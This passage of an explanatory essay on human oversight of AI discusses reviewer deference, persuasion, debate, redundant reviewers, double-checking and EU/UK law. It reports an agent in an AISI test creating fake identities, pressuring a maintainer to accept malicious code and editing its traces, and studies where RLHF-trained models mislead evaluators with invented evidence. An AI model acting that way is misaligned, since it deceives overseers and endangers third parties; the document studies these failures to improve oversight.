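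Professionals can also accept an AI's text without accepting its verdict. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied an AI assistant that drafts reports for analysts who investigate alerts about possible cyberattacks. Analysts who deleted the assistant's recommendation still kept a median of 94% of its draft, compared with 97% for those who accepted the recommendation. Measuring analysts' deference by how much of the draft they keep would therefore exaggerate it. It is harder to tell how much the text they kept, with its selection of evidence, shaped the conclusions they wrote themselves.

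### Training that rewards approval

Companies train many language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. If the raters sometimes mistake a confident wrong answer for a right one, the reward model will tend to make the same mistake. The first model can then earn higher predicted ratings by becoming more accurate or more convincing.

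Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether language models can learn to mislead their reviewers without anyone intending it. They trained small models, now well out of date, to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. People then judged output from before and after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

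The table shows how often the evaluators accepted wrong output, counting only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong output accepted, before training | Wrong output accepted, after training | Rise in approval of all output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
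| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models hardly became more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators' catch rate fell from 59% to 35%. If a reviewer with a 59% catch rate also wrongly overruled 4% of right answers, they would improve on the AI alone only if it was wrong more than 6.3% of the time. With a 35% catch rate, it would have to be wrong more than 10.3% of the time.

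The evaluators put in at least as much effort with the trained models, using the full three minutes for the reading questions, as before, and spending slightly longer on the programs. But the trained reading model gave more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' simple tests even when it failed more demanding ones. Because the evaluators couldn't follow the code, they relied on their tests, which were a weaker check than reading it.

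Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious bugs in the experiment's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the software cut the reading passages so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer in roughly 86–88% of the examples. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model that cannot learn to be right will naturally learn to be persuasive. The software also cut short about 35% of the programming prompts.

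They then repeated the second experiment in the table. With a newer base model and some minor corrections, the problem disappeared, although the model still learned little. When they also fixed the main bugs, training greatly improved the model's real accuracy. They did not repeat the other two experiments.

This criticism seriously weakens the claim that standard training makes models misleading. But the evaluators still accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, whatever had made those models persuasive. Chandna and colleagues also say that they don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The bugs may even help identify when to worry, because a developer who trains a model on problems that it cannot solve and that raters cannot check would recreate the same conditions on purpose. Wen and colleagues found that a model trained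 on correctness itself misled people far less often, so the remedy is to reward verified results where possible.

Other evidence also suggests that raters reward the wrong things. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which people tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Extreme flattery is fairly easy to notice, but a developer who spot-checks answers may miss convincing errors for the same reason the raters did.

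### An agent with false identities

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive a reviewer outside any laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity challenge and disclosed the results in August in its *Incident Report*. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

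In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to accept. It created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

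This can be read as a success for human review. A person with the power to approve dangerous code reviewed it and rejected it, despite pressure from what seemed to be several people. AISI partly credits human review and good security practice with limiting the damage. It also mentions a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment.

AISI was less reassured and called the margin narrow in several cases, because the outcome had depended on people staying alert and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. A single refusal is consistent with either a very high catch rate or a mediocre one. If maintainers refused such attempts 90% of the time, an agent that approached 20 projects would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Human fraudsters can also repeat their attempts, but each one takes up their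 own time.

The people in charge of the test did less well than the maintainer. They had full authority to stop the agent, but AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran. Its general security software detected unusual traffic, and staff then contained the incident within about an hour. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the lack of monitoring was the common factor in this and other recent incidents.

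It is uncertain how often agents would do this in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Some instructions wrongly implied that the agent could not solve the challenge within the rules, although agents also overstepped in some correctly configured runs. AISI cannot yet say how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell emphasised the role of the people who set up the test: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, thinks the incident should be taken extremely seriously because similar behaviour has appeared in several companies' models.

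Their disagreement matters for predicting the next incident, but less for the maintainer, who would have faced the same messages whatever the agent believed. The fake identities also exploited a common shortcut, which is to treat support from several people as independent evidence that a change is sound. The Arup employee relied on a similar shortcut when familiar faces appeared on the video call. Maintainers can protect themselves by giving no weight to support from accounts they have no reason to trust, however good the arguments are.

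### From political opinions to reviewers' decisions

Most large experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions by up to 27%. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

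Views about candidates seem harder to move, at least in the United States. Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points.

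*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) compared GPT-4 with human persuaders in short online debates with 900 participants. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without that information, it had no clear advantage.

None of these numbers translates directly into a catch rate. Suppose a reviewer rates from 0 to 100 how likely an answer is to be right, and approves everything above 50. An argument that adds ten points wins approval only for answers the reviewer would otherwise have rated between about 40 and 50. It changes almost nothing if the reviewer has found a definite error in most of the wrong answers and rates them near zero, but it gets nearly all of them approved if the reviewer has little evidence and rates most of them in the forties.

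Trained reviewers might resist persuasion better than voters, because they can often check a claim against a file and may have to answer for a mistake. But voters have loyalties and long-held views, while a reviewer often has no opinion yet about a new case. This is probably part of why the analysts in the coin-flip trial changed their views much more than most voters do. The two kinds of experiment measure very different things, so a small effect in political experiments gives little reassurance about reviewers.

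Questions with right answers are a closer comparison. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues gave people a quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human tried to persuade them to choose particular answers. Compared with people who worked alone, participants scored about 12 points higher when the AI argued for right answers and about 15 points lower when it argued for wrong ones. The AI was more persuasive than the paid humans in both cases. The participants were ordinary members of the public, and this was apparently also true in a German experiment with about 3,700 people. In that experiment, an AI could help investors choose a fund or lead them to the worse one, according to the news report *KI beeinflusst Auswahl von Aktienfonds*.

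Results for trained people are mixed. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians who saw which treatment plans an AI had listed as worth considering chose those plans more often than unaided clinicians did, whether the plans were good (57% against 30%) or poor (18% against 2%). In DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt∗innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026), however, an experiment with 372 Danish family doctors found that an AI diagnosis convinced them less than an equally informative rapid test did.

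### Giving the other side a voice

If the danger is that a reviewer hears only one side, a second AI could argue the other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The hope is that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. If so, the judge can reach the right answer even when they couldn't work it out alone.

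*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half of the time. The debaters and advisers were people who had read a long story that the judges had not. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Ordinary review of an agent's work resembles consultancy, although a good agent is wrong much less than half of the time.

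Khan and colleagues tested AI debaters on similar questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

That gain of 28 points overstates what debate would do for most reviewers. The judges could not see the story, so most of what they knew about it came from the debate. A reviewer who can open the file already has more information and so has less to gain. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues showed people written arguments and counter-arguments for two competing answers. These participants did about as well as others who saw no arguments.

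Debate may also help people who already hold a view. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Their judgements were 4–10% more accurate after a debate between two AI advisers than after advice from one. The gain is modest, but many people are hard to persuade on these topics.

It is less clear whether debate would catch errors that training has made convincing. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested such aids on subtle, misleading errors. They also tried a technical alternative, a detector based on a model's internal activity. A similar detector had been almost perfect at identifying flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but theirs did little better than guessing on the models in their own experiment. Developers therefore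 have to test a safeguard on errors that arose by accident to know whether it works against accidental persuasion.

Even when a decision has no right answer, as in the coin-flip trial, a debate could show the analyst that there is a choice to make. The agent's one-sided advice tended to hide this. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view before giving their own. The first idea seems better supported, because participants who had already taken a side still abandoned it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, and judging first did not make people more accurate in the heart-sound experiment.

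People who supervise agents already have more to read than they can manage, and debate gives them two arguments to read instead of one. It is therefore most practical for a few decisions that much else depends on, such as what an analysis should measure. It would have been little help to the open-source maintainer, who needed to know whether the other participants in the discussion were real people.

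## Does a second or third reviewer make a decision safer?

An organisation that fears one reviewer will tire, or give in to a persuasive agent, can ask more people to check. The mathematical argument for adding reviewers goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and that each member has the same probability *p* of picking the right one, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, larger groups are right more often, and a very large group is almost never wrong, but if *p* is below one half, larger groups do worse and one person does best.

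For three people, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

Three reviewers who are each right 70% of the time are therefore right 78.4% of the time as a group. If each is right only 40% of the time, the group is right 35.2% of the time.

The formula applies separately to a reviewer's catch rate and false-override rate. The reviewer in the earlier example corrects half of an AI's errors but overturns 4% of its correct decisions, and the AI is wrong 2% of the time. Three such reviewers can do much better or much worse than one, depending on how many must agree to overturn the AI.

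| Who can overturn the AI | Errors corrected, of 20 | Right decisions spoiled, of 980 | Net change in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 10.0 | 39.2 | −29.2 |
| Any one of three | 17.5 | 113.0 | −95.5 |
| Any two of three | 10.0 | 4.6 | +5.4 |
| Only all three together | 2.5 | 0.1 | +2.4 |

The majority catches no more errors than one person does, but it overturns far fewer correct decisions, because two people rarely raise the same unfounded objection by chance. Majority voting works badly when reviewers miss most dangerous cases. Testers of Claude Code refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. A majority of three testers would refuse 5.0%, while letting any one of the three refuse would stop 35.5%.

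### When reviewers make the same mistakes

These figures assume that reviewers err independently, so one reviewer's mistake on a case does not make a colleague's mistake on it more likely. Reviewers who all see the same AI recommendation before they decide are not independent in this sense.

In a hypothetical example, an AI is right 90% of the time. Reviewers who have seen its answer are right 90% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, so they are right in 85% of all cases. By Condorcet's formula, a majority of three would be right 93.9% of the time. The true figure is 91.0%, because the reviewers' mistakes cluster on the cases the AI got wrong. On those cases, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, compared with 40% for a single reviewer. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would see it rise and would not notice that the group catches fewer of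 the AI's mistakes.

Wrong suggestions can make real reviewers right less than half the time, as happened to even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguishes two ways that backups fail together. One failure can cause another, or an outside cause can produce both. Among reviewers, the first happens when a junior reviewer defers to a senior colleague's mistake, and the second when two reviewers are misled by the same forged document. Hiding the senior colleague's opinion would help the junior reviewer, but to catch the forgery, one of the two needs a different source of information.

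### Sagan's argument about nuclear guards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure and described three ways this could happen.

An added component can fail in a way that disables all the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's example of an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures also disable every other engine, for instance by starting a fire. If each engine fails on 1% of flights (an invented figure), the chance of losing all power is 1% with one engine, 0.80% with two and 1.20% with three. The third engine adds more risk through such failures than it removes as a spare. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because any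 new guard might be an insider who helps the attackers.

People also differ from engines because they know they have backups, and they may try less hard as a result. Sagan called this "social shirking"; psychologists usually call it social loafing. It can cancel the benefit of adding reviewers. One reviewer who catches 60% of errors does better than three who ease off and catch 20% each, because the three together catch 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. To match the single reviewer, each of the three would have to catch at least 26.3%.

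Sagan's remaining worry was that people who feel safer take more risks. His main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals failed in the cold. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the company that made the rocket boosters dropped their support for a delay when an official reminded them that each joint had a backup seal. The cold had made both seals less resilient, so the backup failed for the same reason as the main seal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead attributed the decision to procedures that had gradually made known dangers seem acceptable, and both explanations could be partly right.

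Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's conclusion about shirking depends on how strong the effect is, which nobody had measured. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn changed only that reduction, making it 15% or 5% of each guard's current effectiveness. The table gives the resulting effectiveness of the whole force.

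| Guards | Each addition takes off 15 points | Each addition takes off 15% | Each addition takes off 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | almost 100% |

Bunn found the collapse to zero implausible, since many sites employ large guard forces. He pointed out that a larger force can make each guard more effective. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, and one traitor matters much less among 20 defenders than among five. But he also named dangers that Sagan had not mentioned, such as tired guards on longer shifts and hurried background checks on new ones. He proposed settling the question with data from mock attacks.

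Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security, because a guard may be unable to do the job alone. A second guard is then a necessary part of the defence, not a spare. This objection is weaker for reviewers, since each can usually decide a case alone.

*On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* (Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais, 2009) argued that a backup's value depends on how common shared failures are, and that engineers should work on reducing those instead of criticising backups in general. For example, Sagan's aircraft is safer with three engines than with one if fewer than about a third of failures spread. If only 10% spread, the risk with three engines falls to 0.30%, though two engines are still slightly safer.

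*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) partly supports Sagan with a simulation. Adding guards backfired because of infiltrators, and shirking made this worse, but greater risk-taking did not cause a backfire by itself. The result depends partly on assuming that the ability to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows, but an organisation that hires more reviewers can also hire more people to supervise them.

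### More people to deceive

Sagan's insider problem is worse when each added person can approve something alone. If any one of ten reviewers can release a blocked action, an attacker who has a 5% chance of deceiving each reviewer and can try all ten has about a 40% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Requiring two approvals from the ten reduces this to 8.6%. That is still worse than one reviewer whose refusal is final, because the attacker can keep looking for the two most gullible people. If the organisation assigns two specific reviewers and both must approve, the attacker succeeds only 0.25% of the time.

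The effect of independence between reviewers depends on the approval rule. If a forged document fools either all ten reviewers or none of them, the attacker's chance of success stays at 5%, whether the attacker can try all ten or needs approval from both of two assigned reviewers. Independent judgement therefore makes an added reviewer more valuable when every reviewer must approve, and more dangerous when any one of them can approve alone.

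A help desk with dozens of staff who can each reset a password is like the group of ten. Managers can reduce the risk without cutting staff by recording every refusal and sending any further request from the same caller to the person who refused, or to a supervisor who can see the reason for the refusal.

### Two nurses, one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it, so hospitals have tested whether a second checker helps more thoroughly than most organisations have. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these. Nurses made an independent check on only 36 of those, or 1.0%. On 92.5% they made a "primed" check, in which one nurse shared information that could influence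 the other, for example by reading out the answer. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

When the rules required a double check, the odds of an error were 11% lower if it was done than if it wasn't. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Very few of the checks were independent, so the study shows little about whether independent checks work.

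Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses that did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for these. The nurses may have picked the doses where a second look was useful, or checked more carefully because it was their own idea. Nurses who ask for a check may also be more careful anyway.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, tested 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. They prepared medicines in simulations with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs whose members checked separately. Single checks caught 66.3% of errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%. The pairs would have caught 88.6% if both nurses had been as careful as when alone and their mistakes had been unrelated, so the second nurse added only about half the expected gain.

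| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Expected from two unrelated checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |

Experienced nurses came close to the ideal. Early-career nurses gained nothing from a second checker, and the drop from 73% to 67% could be due to chance. They caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which suggests that they relied on the colleague who would check next. Making the checks formally independent did not prevent this, because they still knew that a colleague would check after them.

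What checkers look for may matter as much as how many there are. ECRI's *Independent double checks*, which favours selective use of the practice, cites a simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for medicines meant for another patient. The nurses detected 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity.

Some researchers want to end compulsory double-checking. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* presents their argument and cites a study of what happened when the requirement ended for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months, among 4,417 children, errors, length of stay and deaths in hospital did not rise. This is reassuring about common errors, but fatal mix-ups are so rare that a study of this size could miss an increase in them.

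Hospitals that keep the double-checking rule still have to make it workable. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms or the lack of a second nurse. A second signature on the chart doesn't show that the signer checked anything independently.

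### Mammograms and shared monitoring

In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, either independently or with the second seeing the first one's findings. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews earlier work and reports mixed evidence that this helps. Some studies found that two readers detected slightly more cancers, another found no difference, and in another the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. A study that compared the two arrangements found that independent readers detected marginally more cancers but also raised slightly more false alarms.

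False alarms matter a lot here because only three to five women in every 1,000 screened have cancer. If four women in 1,000 had cancer and a second reader raised detection from 75% to 85%, screening would find 0.4 more cancers. If the same reader also recalled another 1% of the healthy women, about ten more would return for tests, or 25 for each extra cancer found. Many people would accept that trade-off, but it is much less favourable than it looks from the rise in detection alone.

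Cymek also ran two experiments in which volunteers searched grainy images for rare letter Es, a stand-in for tumours. In one, some people worked alone, while others believed they were working in a pair and could not see their partner's marks. Solo inspectors found 39.8% of the targets. Pairs found 70.9%, slightly more than two unrelated solo inspectors would have found, so people in pairs did not seem to loaf. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 compared with 1.6 over 320 images.

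In the other experiment, people in the second position saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for people in the first position, but didn't search significantly less than people working alone. When the marks stopped appearing in the last quarter, pairs still found 67% of the targets. This is limited evidence for open checking, because the marks came from a script and were never wrong. The experiment could test whether people miss what a partner missed, but not whether they accept a partner's false claim, as a nurse might after hearing the wrong dose read aloud.

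Loafing was much stronger when people monitored a machine together. In two aviation studies that Cymek reviews, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals. In simulations of a chemical plant, people checked the automation less often when they had a partner. In one of these simulations, two people together checked it no more often than one person working alone.

The partner's reliability also affects how much people relax. In one experiment, people who proofread a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but not when they followed a less reliable one. In another, people who had heard that their colleague was very experienced searched for flaws as well as others did, apparently because they could see that the colleague missed a third of them. A reviewer who follows a very accurate AI is more like the proofreader with the reliable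 colleague. Cymek notes that recent research suggests people also loaf in teams with robots. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) examined this by having people inspect circuit boards after a robot had inspected them.

### When an added reviewer helps

A second reviewer can catch only the errors the first one missed, and there are usually fewer of these than people expect. Suppose an AI is wrong 50 times in 1,000 and the reviewers perform like the nurses in the 2026 trial. One reviewer leaves about 17 errors. A second removes about six more, so accuracy improves only if the second reviewer changes fewer than six correct decisions to wrong ones. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled decision, the second reviewer can spoil almost 60 correct decisions before the extra review does more harm than good. Second reviews therefore make most sense for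 decisions where a missed error is very harmful, or where the first reviewer is often wrong.

The new reviewer should also know something the first doesn't. ACEP Now's *Cross-checking between emergency physicians reduces adverse events* describes a randomised trial in which pairs of emergency doctors systematically checked each other's cases, and fewer patients suffered adverse events. Most of the reduction was in near misses, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*. An emergency patient often sees only one doctor, who must decide quickly on incomplete information, so a colleague has a good chance of noticing something new.

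Reviewers should judge separately, as the EU's AI Act requires of the two people who verify certain biometric matches. They should also judge before they see the AI's answer, but the heart-sound experiment showed that people may abandon a correct first judgement once the AI disagrees. It is safer to record each answer, compare them and send disagreements to someone else, so that nobody can switch to the AI's answer unnoticed. The same procedure works if one of the reviewers is an AI.

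Someone should also measure each reviewer's results separately, because people put in less effort when nobody can tell who did what. In Cymek's second experiment, people whose marks would go to a partner spent somewhat longer on each image than people working alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

Before hiring a second reviewer, an organisation should also compare the pair with one reviewer given the pair's combined time. Cymek's independent pairs spent a combined 15.3 seconds per image, while solo inspectors spent 8.0. The extra time may explain some of the pairs' advantage, and a single reviewer could have used it too.

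## Should the law require human review of AI decisions?

The law sometimes requires organisations to have a person review their AI's decisions. The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

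GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions that let an organisation automate such a decision. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. Article 22 therefore doesn't require organisations to have a human check every case. A bank can involve an employee in each decision, or it can automate under an exception and provide an employee for customers who ask.

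Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits automated decisions, with some exceptions, or only gives people a right that companies must act on when someone invokes it. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) examined both readings. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice chose the first in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. Under that reading, a company breaks the law as soon as it automates a decision without an exception, even if nobody objects.

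A bank refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that customers would otherwise lose protection, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the lender would be unable to. After this judgment, a lender probably can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, by having an employee sign off on a score that nearly always determines the outcome.

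The rule may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it as a permission with conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, reports that a compromise among member states in May restored the "right not to be subject" wording. The compromise also moved one of the Commission's clarifications into the law's preamble, where it has less force. Under that clarification, automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 and that the European Parliament expects to agree on its own in February. Until the two sides reach a deal,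 the 2018 text applies.

### The EU AI Act and the UK's new rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

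Article 14 also names automation bias and requires makers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. Awareness is a weak remedy, since the students in Skitka's experiment usually followed their computer aid's wrong instructions even though they knew it could be wrong. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch or how many correct decisions they overturn.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks faces out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two passport officers like those in the Sydney test had to agree and their mistakes were unrelated, they would accept 2% of wrong matches instead of 14%, but reject 12% of right ones instead of 6%. That is a sensible trade where a false match could lead to an arrest, although a very close lookalike would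 probably fool both officers. But if EU or national lawmakers consider the second check disproportionate, they can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match does the most harm.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU had planned to introduce them for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* set new dates.

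| AI system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| New systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

An employer that starts using a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without Article 14 applying, as long as the system's design doesn't change significantly.

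The UK has loosened its rules. It replaced its version of Article 22 with new Articles 22A–22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. Since February 2026, organisations may generally automate significant decisions that don't use sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. In the United States, Spatola names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the states whose new frameworks for government AI include measures such as human review.

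### A hearing from someone who can respond

Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain why their situation is unusual. An official can listen, ask questions and change the decision if the explanation is good. Many people think the state owes this chance to anyone whose life it disrupts, even if the original decision was correct. The legal guide *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* links the rule to human dignity and describes the rule as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision".

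Green (2022) explains in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* why fairness requires human discretion as well as rules. Judges, teachers and social workers apply policies whose goals are vague and often conflict. Fixed rules treat everyone alike but cannot anticipate every case, so someone needs the discretion to adapt them.

But a hearing doesn't make up for a wrong decision. Someone entitled to a benefit would presumably rather receive it from a machine than be wrongly denied it by a person. Many people who need a hearing also won't get one if the law offers human review only on request. Green observes that they have to ask after the decision has already harmed them, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. Language models can now also discuss an applicant's reasons and revise their answers, so it is no longer clear that responding to reasons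 requires a person.

Defenders of the hearing can accept most of this, because a hearing doesn't have to replace the automated decision for everyone. Suppose an official wrongly overturns 4% of right decisions. Reviewing 1,000 people's right decisions would make 40 of them wrong, but if only 50 of those people asked for a hearing, it would make two wrong. The agency could also let the official change only refusals, so that nobody would risk losing a benefit by asking. Dishonest applicants could try to deceive the official, but they would gain far less from a single benefit claim than attackers stood to gain from Arup's bank account. An applicant may also reasonably want to explain the loss of a home to someone who understands why a home matters, and whom they can blame if the answer is unjust, rather than to a language model.

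### Someone who answers for the decision

Automation can leave nobody responsible for a decision. The agency may blame the supplier, the supplier may blame the data, and the person affected has no one to question. If the law requires a named official to approve the decision, that official has a reason to be careful and can be asked to justify it. In *Better together*, Corrêa (2025) identifies accountability as one of three claims that link human oversight to fairness.

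The official risks being blamed without having had any real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person working closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the system and the organisations behind it.

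Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The three companies that produced the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated further, but they had not chosen the system, and punishing them did not improve it.

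Blaming the human overseer can also be partly fair. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

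The law can reduce misplaced blame by holding the organisation responsible for its choice of system and for the reviewers' workload. Utah's contract for the acne pilot similarly holds the company responsible for its monitoring. This preserves accountability without anyone having to approve each case. But it doesn't give the applicant a person who can explain the decision, so there is still a case for a named official. That official should answer only for errors they had the time and information to notice.

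### Facts the system does not have

A good reason to let a person overrule an AI system is that its designers can't list in advance every fact that might matter. In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given night. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg can make a better prediction by ignoring it. The hotline workers in Allegheny County did well at overruling their system when a fault gave them wrong risk scores.

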